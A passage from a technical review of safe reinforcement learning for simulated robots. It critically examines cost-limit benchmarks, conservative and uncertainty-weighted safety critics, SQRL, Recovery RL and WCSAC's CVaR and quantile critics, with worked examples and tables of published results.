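| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost and exceeded the cost limit on nearly every task. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors in CPO and inferred that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the predictor that had provided the safety margin in 2017 and didn't report a run with it.

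The Lagrangian methods met the limit partly by doing less of the task. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned none of the unconstrained return and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5%. CPO earned 55%, but its excess cost was slightly higher than that of unconstrained PPO.

Later runs suggest that the 2019 code accounted for part of the gap. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on four navigation tasks for Safety-Gymnasium. The average cost was 2.0–3.7 times the limit with OpenAI's original code and 1.1–1.8 times with the group's own code. CPO still broke the limit in all twelve combinations of task and code, so its failure doesn't come from a single faulty implementation. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rose instead, from 0.8–1.0 times the limit with OpenAI's code to 0.9–1.3 times with the group's code.

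On all 20 navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each exceeded the cost limit on 12, and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on 6. In Ji and colleagues' OmniSafe results, CPO exceeded the limit of 25 on all eight navigation tasks, with an average cost of 40. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on six, with an average of 29, and PPO-Lagrangian on five, with an average of 33. CPO has therefore continued to do poorly at meeting the limit, while the Lagrangian methods have done less well than their earlier good record suggested. All of these algorithms are on-policy, but Li and Kooij cite the OmniSafe benchmark as evidence that off-policy methods also struggle to meet the limit.

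### What a limit of 25 permits

A robot that exactly meets the limit in every training episode has 25 violations per 1,000 steps, or 250,000 over the 10 million steps that Ray and colleagues used for Point and Car. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, so the same rate gives 2.5 million violations. The 250,000 violations could be 25,000 drives through hazards, each lasting ten steps, or as many as 250,000 separate collisions with gremlins.

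A lower limit allows proportionally fewer violations. Li and Kooij use limits of 5 for velocity tasks and 10 for navigation, which would permit 50,000 and 100,000 violations in 10 million steps. Even these numbers would be unacceptable if a violation meant hitting a person, so meeting such a limit is a much weaker achievement than avoiding accidents.

Ray and colleagues saw another obstacle to keeping safety costs low during training. An algorithm that learns only from fresh experience has to keep encountering unsafe situations to learn about them. The researchers therefore thought methods with a memory or a learned model of the environment deserved particular attention.

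The cost per episode can also be misleading when episodes differ in length. Some algorithms in OmniSafe end an episode once the cost reaches the limit, and a few of them have an average cost of exactly 25.00. A robot that reached a cost of 25 in the first 200 steps of every episode would meet the limit, but its cost rate would be 0.125 per step, five times the usual target.

### What averages can hide

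Suppose three training runs with different random seeds produce policies with average costs of 0, 0 and 45, and the limit is 25. The mean cost is 15, well under the limit, but one of the three policies exceeds it by 80%. Ray and colleagues' measure of excess cost sets negative values to zero before averaging over runs, so the three runs have excesses of 0, 0 and 20, with a mean of 6.7. Within each run, however, the measure averages cost over episodes first, so low-cost episodes can still offset episodes that exceed the limit.

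Published results contain likely cases of this. OmniSafe reports a mean cost of 20.80 with a standard deviation of 35.78 for PPO-Lagrangian on a button task with the Point robot. Costs can't be negative, so if every result had been within the limit of 25, the standard deviation would be at most about 10. Some results were therefore over the limit, and if there were ten results in total, at least one was above 75.

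Averaging over tasks can have the same effect. Safety-Gymnasium (Ji et al.) reports that all the safe algorithms met the limit on the velocity tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian averages 0.98 times the limit over the six tasks, but on the humanoid task it reaches 2.38 times the limit, or about 60 unsafe steps per episode.

Ji and colleagues also sorted results from training into bands from strongly safe to strongly unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian had more results than CPO in both extreme bands, while CPO stayed closer to the limit. An average can't show this difference because very safe results offset very unsafe ones.

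A small test can miss the bad episodes altogether, but it can also include too many of them. The finished policy in the training example above has a true average of 20, which is within the limit. In a test of ten episodes, there is a 26% chance that at least two are bad, which would bring the average to 40 or more and make the policy appear to break the limit.

### What a test without failures proves

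Suppose a finished policy completes 1,000 independent test episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate per episode is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1000. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

A policy with a failure rate above 0.3% would pass such a test less than 5% of the time, so passing shows with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.3%. It doesn't show that the rate is zero, because a policy that fails on average once in 1,000 episodes still has a 37% chance of passing.

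For tests of more than a few dozen episodes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes. If none of the 128 test episodes in *CRAX* contained a failure, the bound would be 2.3%. For ten episodes without a failure, it is 26%.

The calculation assumes that all the episodes test the same policy under the conditions in which it will be used. If the 1,000 episodes come from ten training runs with 100 each, the bound of 0.3% applies to the average failure rate of the ten policies. The bound for any single policy is about 3%. The bound also fails if researchers test many versions of a policy and report only one that happened to pass.

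Much lower failure rates take far more testing to demonstrate. Showing with the same confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one in a million episodes would take about 3 million test episodes without a failure. At 1,000 steps each, that is 3 billion steps, 300 times as many as Ray and colleagues used to train a Point or Car robot.

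## Conservative Safety Critics and the price of pessimism

One remedy for a cost critic that tends to underestimate cost is to train it to overestimate instead. Such a conservative critic makes the robot avoid some actions that are actually safe, and if its predictions are far too high, the robot may stop learning its task. The result depends largely on how much the predictions rise and for which actions.

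Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a conservative critic on a minimal safety signal, which is 1 when the robot fails catastrophically, for example by falling over, and 0 otherwise. Because a failure ends the episode, each episode contains at most one, and the average number of failures per episode equals the probability of failure. The method limits this probability to a chosen value χ, so χ = 0.03 permits failures in 3 of every 100 episodes. The critic's output Q_C(s, a) estimates the discounted probability that the robot will fail after taking action a in state s.

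### Which predictions go up

The training objective comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for offline learning that guards against overestimated rewards with a penalty that lowers the predicted reward of the policy's actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reversed the sign of this penalty and applied it to cost. Their critic minimises

α(E_D[Q_C(s, a)] − E_π[Q_C(s, a)]) + ½ E_D[(Q_C(s, a) − y)²].

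E_D averages over the states and actions in the replay buffer, while E_π uses the same states with actions from the current policy. The squared term is the ordinary temporal-difference loss with target y. The remaining terms raise the predicted risk of the current policy's actions and lower that of the stored actions, and α sets the strength of this adjustment.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a critic that stores a separate number for every state and action. If the policy takes an action with probability π, and that action makes up a share β of the stored actions in the same state, the objective reaches its minimum at

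Q_C = y + α(π/β − 1).

Suppose the stored actions in some state are 40% left turns, 40% straight ahead and 20% right turns, while the current policy chooses them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. With the paper's value of α = 0.5, the predicted risk rises by 0.25 for turning left, falls by 0.25 for going straight and stays the same for turning right. The average prediction, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, rises by 0.10. This average can never fall, so the critic overestimates the policy's overall risk.

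The penalty raises the critic's risk estimates most for actions that the policy has recently begun to favour, so it works against the policy's tendency to pick actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

Conversely, the penalty lowers the predicted risk of actions that the policy has given up. If the buffer contains many drives towards a hazard that the policy no longer makes, their predicted risk falls by up to 0.5. A neural network won't follow the formula exactly, because its predictions for different actions share weights, but the penalty still pushes them in the same direction.

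### Rejecting risky actions

The critic also screens actions before the robot executes them. If the policy proposes an action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold ε, it proposes another. The program draws up to 100 actions and executes the one with the lowest predicted risk, even if none is under the threshold.

The threshold changes after every epoch, which is a batch of episodes between policy updates:

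ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V̂),

where V̂ is the failure rate in the previous epoch. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, an epoch without failures gives a threshold of 0.0003, and a failure rate of 2% gives 0.0001. At 3% or more, the threshold is zero or negative, and practically no action can pass. With χ = 0, it is never above zero. Since the critic overestimates risk by design, the robot probably executes the least risky of 100 rejected actions much of the time.

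Taking the lowest of 100 predictions brings back some of the bias that the penalty removes. If the 100 actions are equally risky and the prediction errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest prediction is on average 0.25 too low. Errors for similar actions are usually correlated, so the real effect is smaller.

### The bound on failures

The policy update resembles CPO's, but with a Lagrange multiplier on the predicted probability of failure. As in CPO, the current policy's failure rate comes from recent episodes, so overestimating this probability by the same amount for every action does not affect the update.

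Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that each new policy satisfies, with high probability,

V_C(π_new) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)².

V_C(π_new) is the new policy's probability of failure, and χ is the limit. ζ is the error from measuring the old policy's failure rate on a finite number of episodes, which shrinks with more episodes. The last term is the excess in the CPO bound, about 1,400ε_C at the paper's settings (γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01). The conservative critic contributes Δ, the average amount by which it overestimates how much riskier the new policy's actions are than the old policy's. This is divided by 1 − γ, so it lowers the bound by 100Δ.

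For the reduction to cancel the excess, Δ must be at least 14 times ε_C. If ε_C is 0.05, the critic must overestimate the added risk by at least 0.7. The proof by Bharadhwaj and colleagues uses the worst case, ε_C = 2, which requires a Δ of at least 28. That is impossible if the critic outputs probabilities. Differences between probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so the critic can't overestimate one by more than 2.

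The critic would reject every action long before that point. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that with a very large α the program would keep drawing actions forever, so they stop at 100. They acknowledge that this limit breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

Another theorem shows that if χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the total number of failures grows at most with the square root of the training time, so quadrupling the training time at most doubles the total. The bound also contains the square root of the number of states times the number of actions, both of which are infinite for a robot with continuous positions and controls.

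### What the experiments found

The five test tasks were all simulated. A point robot and a car had to reach a goal in a maze with traps. Each step in a trap used up one of 25 health points, and a failure was recorded only when none were left. A robot arm had to push an upright block across a table without toppling it in one task and keep a block inside a rectangle in another. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a controller that could already stand.

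Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their method with four others: CPO, an unconstrained agent, the same agent with a penalty of 10 for each failure, and a method that estimates risk from the disagreement among 20 critics. They ran each with four random seeds and a limit of χ = 0.03, although the appendix gives 0.05 for the same comparison.

The conservative critic reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or higher rewards. CPO and the 20-critic method also ended with almost no failures, so most of the advantage came early in training. Stricter values of χ reduced failures but slowed learning.

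It is less clear that pessimism produced the improvement. Performance was nearly the same with α set to 0.05, 0.5 and 5, a hundredfold range in penalty strength. Screening 100 candidate actions might reduce failures even with an ordinary critic. A run with α = 0 would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one. The closest comparison is with the 20-critic method, which also uses a safety critic.

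Even with χ = 0, the robots failed quite often at first. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this to the critic's errors early in training. Failure rates dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps.

### Before the first failure

Suppose a robot has driven for 50 episodes without failing. Every recorded cost is 0, so if the network's cost predictions start near zero, ordinary training keeps them near zero, even when the robot is in front of a trap.

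The penalty raises some of these predictions by an amount that depends on π/β, which measures how much more often the policy now takes an action than earlier policies did. If turning towards a trap and turning away from it are equally new, both get the same increase. A larger α makes all the increases larger without changing which action has the lowest predicted risk. At this stage, the critic can only steer the robot away from unfamiliar actions, so the robot may avoid a harmless new route and follow a familiar one towards a trap it has not yet reached.

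Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that a robot that learns only from a binary failure signal has to fail a few times. In the car maze, they tried to reduce the number of failures by giving every method 1,000 examples in advance, each marked safe or unsafe according to whether the car was inside a trap. All the methods then failed less often, and the drop was especially large for the one with the conservative critic.

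### Collecting failures in advance

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) relies on experience gathered before the real task. Its algorithm, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), first trains a policy and a critic on an easier task where failures do little harm. During this phase, it chooses actions whose predicted risk is just under the threshold, so that the critic gets examples from the boundary between safe and unsafe. On the real task, the robot draws several actions, discards those with a predicted risk above the threshold, and chooses among the rest according to the policy's probabilities.

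In a simulated navigation task, the robot could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round. With SQRL, it fell into the lava in only 1% of cases while learning the real task. In another task, a four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4. With SQRL, it fell about 5% of the time, while an unconstrained soft actor-critic agent with the same preparation fell about three times as often. In a third task, a robot hand had to rotate a cube. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the unconstrained agent did the task better because SQRL was too cautious.

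These rates exclude failures from the first phase, which lasted 500,000 steps for the four-legged robot and a million for the hand. Excluding them is reasonable if the first phase takes place in a simulator, but not if the robot has to learn from real falls. The second phase was also simulated, so the experiments don't test the move from a simulator to a physical robot.

The filter has a short horizon. With the default discount factor of 0.7, a failure that is certain to happen in n steps adds 0.7ⁿ to the predicted risk. This is 0.12 at six steps, just above the default threshold of 0.1, and 0.08 at seven. The filter therefore accepts an action that makes failure certain, as long as the failure is at least seven steps away.

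Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the risk stays below the threshold under four assumptions:

- The critic's predictions are exact for every state and action in its experience.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- The first phase covers every state and action that occurs in the second.
- Every safe state has an action that leads to another safe state.

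The coverage assumption is hard to satisfy because the second task is new. A robot that runs a third faster will probably reach postures it has never reached before, and the critic's predictions there may be too low. A robot already past its balance point may also have no safe action left.

SQRL's critic became too pessimistic even without a penalty that encourages pessimism. The replay buffer contains data from early, reckless policies, so a cautious action can look dangerous because a reckless one followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic mainly on recent episodes in which it filtered the policy's actions. Their theory also calls for computing the critic's training targets from filtered actions, but early in training the critic rejected most safe actions, so they computed the targets from unfiltered actions instead.

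### A separate policy for getting out of danger

*Recovery RL*, by Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), also collects violations in advance but uses two policies, a task policy that maximises reward and ignores safety, and a recovery policy that minimises predicted risk. The recovery policy takes over when the critic's risk prediction for the task policy's action exceeds a threshold. The method also trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher prediction, which counteracts underestimation.

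A simple script collected the violations by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In one navigation task, 455 of the 8,000 recorded steps had a violation. In a task where a robot arm had to lift a block out of a group without toppling any, 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps had one. All the competing methods with a safety critic received the same data.

Thananjeyan and colleagues divided the number of successes by the number of violations over all of training, adding 1 to each to avoid division by zero. Their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks with ten seeds each, and three times as high in three runs on a physical surgical robot. The simulated comparisons included SQRL.

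The ratio leaves out the violations collected before training. If a robot has 900 successes and 9 violations during training, the ratio is about 90. Including the 455 earlier violations reduces it to about 2. The earlier violations may do much less harm because people can supervise the data collection, but someone still has to be able to cause hundreds of them safely.

On the block-lifting task, performance fell sharply when Thananjeyan and colleagues skipped the advance training, but much less when they only stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy afterwards. The method still worked well with only 1,000 recorded steps, which would include about 18 violations if violations were as common in them as in the full set.

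They also checked which part of the system was responsible for the remaining violations. On the block-lifting task, the recovery policy was already in control in more than 95% of these violations, so the critic had flagged the danger but the recovery policy couldn't avoid it, sometimes perhaps because the warning came too late. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation occurred. The critic had underestimated the risk every time, even though there were 649 recorded steps with violations and the system used the higher of two predictions.

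### When everything looks dangerous

A constant overestimate tightens the cost limit, just as a constant underestimate loosens it. If the critic in the hazard example overestimates discounted cost by 0.4 everywhere, and the multiplier depends on its predictions, the algorithm enforces a limit of 21 unsafe steps per episode instead of 25, and the robot earns less reward than it could.

The loss is greater when predictions reach a ceiling. Suppose two actions have true failure probabilities of 0.05 and 0.35, and the critic can't output more than 1. If it adds 0.5 to both, the difference is still 0.30. If it adds 0.8, the predictions are 0.85 and 1, and the difference falls to 0.15. If it adds 1, both predictions are 1, and the policy can't use them to identify the safer action.

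Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that conservative critics suffer from this kind of flattening. A policy learns from the gradient of the predicted cost, which shows how the prediction changes when the robot steers or accelerates slightly differently. They say that raising predictions over large areas makes this gradient weak or misleading. The policy then gives up reward around harmless spots to avoid cost that isn't there, and gets too little guidance on which way to turn near real hazards.

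One comparison of predicted and true cost maps used CarGoal2, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a car has to reach a goal among 20 hazards. The mean squared error of the gradient was 0.58 for an ordinary cost critic and 1.95 for a conservative one, so the conservative critic gave poor directions for moving between hazardous and safe areas. However, it had the lowest error on a measure of how well the map separates those areas, 0.04 against 0.09.

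### Pessimism only where the critic is uncertain

The Uncertain Safety Critic, the method that Bethell and colleagues propose, varies the strength of the penalty from one stored step to the next. For each step in a training batch, it calculates

u = gᵀ(Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + kI)⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the critic's prediction with respect to the network's weights, the sum runs over the batch, and kI is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The score is low when many other steps in the batch affect the weights in a similar way, and high when the step is unusual.

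The penalty's weight is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. Because the sum includes the step itself, u is always below 1. A familiar step with u = 0.05 and a below-average predicted cost gets a weight of 0.05, while an unusual step with u = 0.9 and an above-average predicted cost gets 1.28, about 26 times as much.

To compute the penalty, Bethell and colleagues compare the stored action with actions drawn at random from all those available to the robot, whereas Bharadhwaj and colleagues used actions from the current policy. Bethell and colleagues argue that random actions are more likely to be dangerous and so produce a stronger penalty.

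However, the published formula has the same sign as ordinary conservative Q-learning. Minimising it lowers the predicted cost of the random actions and raises that of the stored one, which conflicts with the stated aim of caution about poorly known actions. The sign may be a misprint, but if the code follows the formula, the method is pessimistic about actions the robot has already taken.

A refinement stage then tries to reduce the uncertainty itself. It selects the steps with the highest scores, finds similar steps with reliable predictions, and trains the critic towards the average of their costs, giving closer neighbours more weight. A further term discourages large changes to the predictions. This averaging is risky when hazards are small or rare. If all the neighbours of an uncertain step are safe, the critic learns to treat that step as safe, even if it lies inside a narrow hazard.

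### Costs and returns with the Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell and colleagues used six tasks. In CarGoal1 and CarGoal2, a car drives to a goal among 9 or 20 hazards. In CarButton1 and CarButton2, it must press the correct button, with more hazards in the second version. In FetchReach, a robot arm must reach a point without moving too fast or too jerkily, and in HalfCheetah, a simulated animal must run below a speed limit. The baselines included CPO and two Lagrangian methods as well as the three in the table below. DDPG is an off-policy actor-critic algorithm, used here without any constraint. Each entry gives the average return and then the average cost per episode during training, over five runs.

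| Task | Cost limit | DDPG | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.02 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
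| FetchReach | 5.0 | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The Uncertain Safety Critic had a lower cost than the conservative critic on five of the six tasks and a higher return on four. Its average cost was still above the limit on four tasks, though only barely on CarGoal2. These averages include early training, so they don't show whether the finished policies met the limit.

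The headline result of *Safe But Not Sorry* is a reduction in safety violations of about 40%. The conference version (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) specifies that this figure is for the CarButton1 task and is relative to DDPG, which has no safety mechanism. Each contact with a hazard adds 0.2 to the cost in the car tasks, so the reduction is from about 48 contacts per episode to 30. The conservative critic reduced contacts further, to 28, but with a lower return.

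The other headline figure is a reduction of about 83% in gradient error on CarGoal2, from 0.58 with the ordinary critic to 0.10 with the new method. The new method took up to twice as long to train as the others.

The results only partly support the claim that uniform pessimism stalls learning. The conservative critic had higher returns than the ordinary one on four of the six tasks, whereas stalled learning should have lowered them. It also had higher costs on four tasks, including HalfCheetah, where its cost was more than eight times as high. The claim fits FetchReach best, where the conservative critic's return was well below the ordinary critic's. These runs don't reproduce the original method exactly, because Bethell and colleagues built all the critics on DDPG and used graded costs instead of a binary failure signal.

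Without the refinement step, the new method's costs were higher on every task, and they exceeded the conservative critic's on all four car tasks. Easing the pessimism therefore increased cost, as expected, and the refinement step offset the increase on three of those four tasks.

Bethell and colleagues also tested finished policies in ten runs per task. Policies trained with the Uncertain Safety Critic completed the button tasks in every run. Those trained with the conservative critic succeeded in 7 of 10 runs on CarButton1 and 8 of 10 on CarButton2, and those trained with the ordinary critic succeeded in 5 and 0. The ordinary critic's policies incurred no cost in these tests, but their average return on CarButton2 was close to zero, so the car probably did very little there, even without a conservative critic.

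The new method's average test costs were 20.3 on CarGoal2, 15.9 on CarButton1 and 13.6 on CarButton2, against a limit of 5, but the tests may use a different scale from the limit. All the test costs for the car tasks add up to whole numbers over the ten runs, which would be very unlikely if each contact cost 0.2. If each contact counted as 1 in the tests, the limit of 5 would be equivalent to 25 contacts, and all three averages would be below it.

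## Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic and limits on the worst episodes

A limit on average cost permits occasional very bad episodes, so *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) puts the limit on the worst episodes instead. Its algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, is SAC-Lagrangian with a critic that also predicts how widely the cost-return varies.

One of their examples shows that most episodes can exceed a cost limit even when the average cost meets it. At each of an episode's two steps, the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, with no reward or cost. The cost limit is 1.95 per episode. A policy that moves with 90% probability at each step has an average cost of 1.8, which meets the limit, but 81% of its episodes have a cost of 2.

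### Value at risk and CVaR

Both measures depend on a risk level α, the fraction of worst cases they consider. Value at risk is the smallest cost-return that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed. CVaR is the average cost-return in the worst fraction α:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of the cost-return. For instance, 90% of episodes have a cost-return at or below the 0.9-quantile. With α = 1, CVaR is the mean cost-return.

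Suppose the cost-return is 100 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The mean is 5, well under a limit of 25. Value at risk at the 5% level is 0, because only 5% of episodes have a cost-return above 0, and it would still be 0 if those episodes had a cost-return of 1,000. CVaR at the 5% level is 100. At the 10% level, half of the worst episodes have a cost-return of 100 and half have 0, so CVaR is 50. At the 50% level, it is only 10.

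Yang and colleagues define CVaR slightly differently, as the average over all episodes whose cost is at or above the value at risk. The two definitions agree for smooth distributions but can differ when many episodes have identical costs. In the example, every episode has a cost of at least 0, so their formula gives 5 at both the 5% and the 10% level. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the integral because it handles such ties correctly.

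A CVaR limit also restricts how often episodes can exceed it. If CVaR at the 10% level is at most 25, then fewer than 10% of episodes cost more than 25, since otherwise the worst tenth would average more than 25. A limit on the mean is much weaker. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) prove in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that when costs can't be negative, CVaR can be as high as the mean divided by the level α. A policy with a mean of 25 could therefore average 250 in its worst tenth. The extreme case is a distribution with two outcomes, like the one in the example.

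### The Gaussian critic

WCSAC replaces the predicted average cost Q_c with a predicted CVaR, Γ, in both places where SAC-Lagrangian uses it. The policy minimises −Q_r + λΓ plus the entropy term, and the multiplier λ rises when the average Γ is above the discounted limit.

To calculate Γ, the 2021 version assumes that future cost follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution:

Γ = Q_c + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α] √V_c.

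V_c is the predicted variance of future cost, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor in brackets is 0 for α = 1, 0.80 for α = 0.5, 1.75 for α = 0.1 and 2.06 for α = 0.05. Γ is therefore the predicted mean plus that many standard deviations.

One network learns the mean by ordinary temporal-difference learning, and another learns the variance. The variance target is the average of

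c² + 2γcQ_c′ + γ²(V_c′ + Q_c′²)

over the possible next states and actions, minus Q_c². The primes mark predictions for the next state. Even a step that costs nothing can contribute variance. If the robot is equally likely to reach a state with a predicted cost of 0 or one with a predicted cost of 10, the variance is about 25 although neither prediction is uncertain in itself. Because the target contains the predicted means, errors in the mean also distort the variance.

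In the example with a cost of 100 in 5% of episodes, the variance is 0.05 × 100² − 5² = 475 and the standard deviation is 21.8. The formula gives the following values.

| Risk level | True CVaR | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 50 |
| 10% | 50 | 43 |
| 50% | 10 | 22 |

The formula underestimates CVaR for the worst few per cent and overestimates it for the worst half. The example is the worst case at the 5% level, because no other distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a higher CVaR.

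With a limit of 25, the underestimate does no harm in this example, because 50 and 43 are both over the limit and the multiplier still rises. But if the bad episodes cost 40 instead of 100, all the figures shrink in proportion, and at the 5% level the formula gives 20 when the true CVaR is 40. The multiplier then falls, even though the worst episodes exceed the limit by 15.

Yang and colleagues tested this version on StaticEnv, a Safety Gym task with one fixed hazard and one fixed goal. The cost limit was 15. They trained three policies with each algorithm and ran each policy for 100 test episodes.

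| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no constraint | 0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its limit on mean cost, but about 99% of its total cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. Those episodes had much higher costs than the worst tenth without a constraint. Every version of WCSAC met the CVaR limit for its own risk level, but only the α = 0.1 version kept the cost of its worst tenth under 15, and it had the lowest return in the table.

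The result for α = 0.9 is surprising, because averaging over the worst 90% of episodes is hardly stricter than averaging over all of them. For the SAC-Lagrangian policies, it raises the average cost only from 14.3 to 15.9. The Gaussian formula would have given about 23, because the costs of these policies have a standard deviation of at least 42. WCSAC's policies may therefore have been cautious at mild risk levels because its formula overestimated CVaR. With only three training runs, chance could also explain part of the difference.

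### The quantile critic

For the journal version, Yang and colleagues added an implicit quantile network as a critic, which makes no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution. The design comes from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The network takes a fraction τ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs C_τ(s, a), the τ-quantile of future cost.

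It learns by quantile regression. If δ is the target minus the prediction, the loss is τ|δ| when the prediction is too low and (1 − τ)|δ| when it is too high. For τ = 0.9, predicting too little is nine times as expensive as predicting too much. The prediction settles where nine targets lie below it for every one above, which is the 0.9-quantile. The critic builds its targets from its own predictions for the next state:

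δ = c + γC_τ′(s′, a′) − C_τ(s, a).

The algorithm draws τ and τ′ independently and at random, so over many updates it trains its estimate of each quantile on the whole range of possible future costs.

To estimate CVaR, the algorithm draws several values of τ between 1 − α and 1 and averages the critic's outputs. In the two-outcome example with α = 0.1, a perfect critic outputs 100 when τ is above 0.95, which is about half the draws, and 0 otherwise. The average over many draws is 50, which is correct, but an estimate from a few draws is noisy.

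Quantile critics have since become common in this field. Li and Kooij's method uses them, as does ORAC, an algorithm they cite.

### One peak or two

To find out when the assumption of a normal distribution fails, Yang and colleagues invented a game about spies. On each mission, a spy chooses a level of risk a between 0 and 1. The mission yields useful information (the reward) and leaves traces (the cost). The cost is a random number between 0.5a and 1.5a, and higher risk brings more reward on average.

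In one version, the limit is 25 and every spy completes 100 missions. The total cost is a sum of many independent amounts, so it is close to normally distributed. In the other version, the limit is 15 and spies who have gathered too little information after five missions must retire. The distribution of total costs then has two peaks, one at a low cost for spies who retire early and one at a high cost for the rest. Yang and colleagues trained each algorithm for 30,000 steps and ran the finished policies for 10,000 episodes.

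With α = 1, both critics produced policies with an average cost close to the limit in both versions. With α = 0.1 and a single peak, both kept CVaR under 25, although the Gaussian critic was more cautious than necessary. With two peaks, only the Gaussian critic exceeded its CVaR limit. The quantile critic was safe at every risk level tested, while the Gaussian critic was safe for α from 0.7 to 1.0 and got worse as α fell.

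Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of the distribution, but the critic had probably also learned too low a mean or variance. Under the rules of the game, even a spy who takes no risk at all avoids early retirement more than three quarters of the time, so the high peak contains most of the episodes. For such a distribution, the Gaussian formula with the correct mean and standard deviation overestimates CVaR at the 10% level.

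### Results in Safety Gym

The main comparison covers three Safety Gym tasks, with ten training runs per algorithm and 100 test episodes per run. On StaticEnv, now with a limit of 8, both critics met the CVaR limit at α = 0.5. The table shows results for the two harder tasks, PointGoal and CarButton, each with a limit of 25. "Worst half" means CVaR at the 50% level.

| Algorithm | PointGoal: return | Mean cost | Worst half | CarButton: return | Mean cost | Worst half |
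|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 28.85 | 62.77 | 71.59 | 21.36 | 201.06 | 247.13 |
| CPO | 21.48 | 42.99 | 50.39 | 3.62 | 80.16 | 116.31 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.81 | 24.47 | 30.11 | 0.45 | 26.18 | 35.09 |
| Gaussian, α = 1 | 23.08 | 40.39 | 61.19 | 11.45 | 65.03 | 80.86 |
| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 19.50 | 37.23 | 38.29 | 7.06 | 58.51 | 62.97 |
| Quantile, α = 1 | 15.46 | 23.41 | 28.74 | 1.40 | 24.02 | 32.34 |
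| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 9.23 | 20.80 | 22.60 | 0.64 | 15.95 | 20.13 |

Only the quantile critic met its own limit on both tasks, and with α = 0.5 it also kept the worst half of episodes under 25. But the return on CarButton fell to 3% of the unconstrained agent's, so the car was barely doing its task.

Most of the improvement comes from changing the critic rather than from CVaR. With α = 1, both versions limit the mean cost, and the one with the Gaussian critic is SAC-Lagrangian. Changing only the critic reduced the average cost on PointGoal from 40.39 to 23.41. Lowering the risk level α from 1 to 0.5 reduced it by about 3 with either critic.

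The Gaussian version probably failed here because its estimate of the mean cost was too low. The multiplier shrank early in training, as it did with SAC-Lagrangian. The normal assumption can't explain this failure either. The formula never gives less than the predicted mean, and the true mean at α = 0.5 was 37.23, so an accurate prediction of the mean would have put the result far over the limit. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression improves exploration and prevents overfitting, but they didn't test this explanation.

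### The bias from the Huber loss

WCSAC and most other quantile methods replace the exact quantile loss, usually with the quantile Huber loss. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) explains that the exact loss's gradient stays the same size however close the prediction is to the target, which makes training less stable. The Huber version squares errors smaller than a threshold κ and penalizes larger ones linearly, as the exact loss does.

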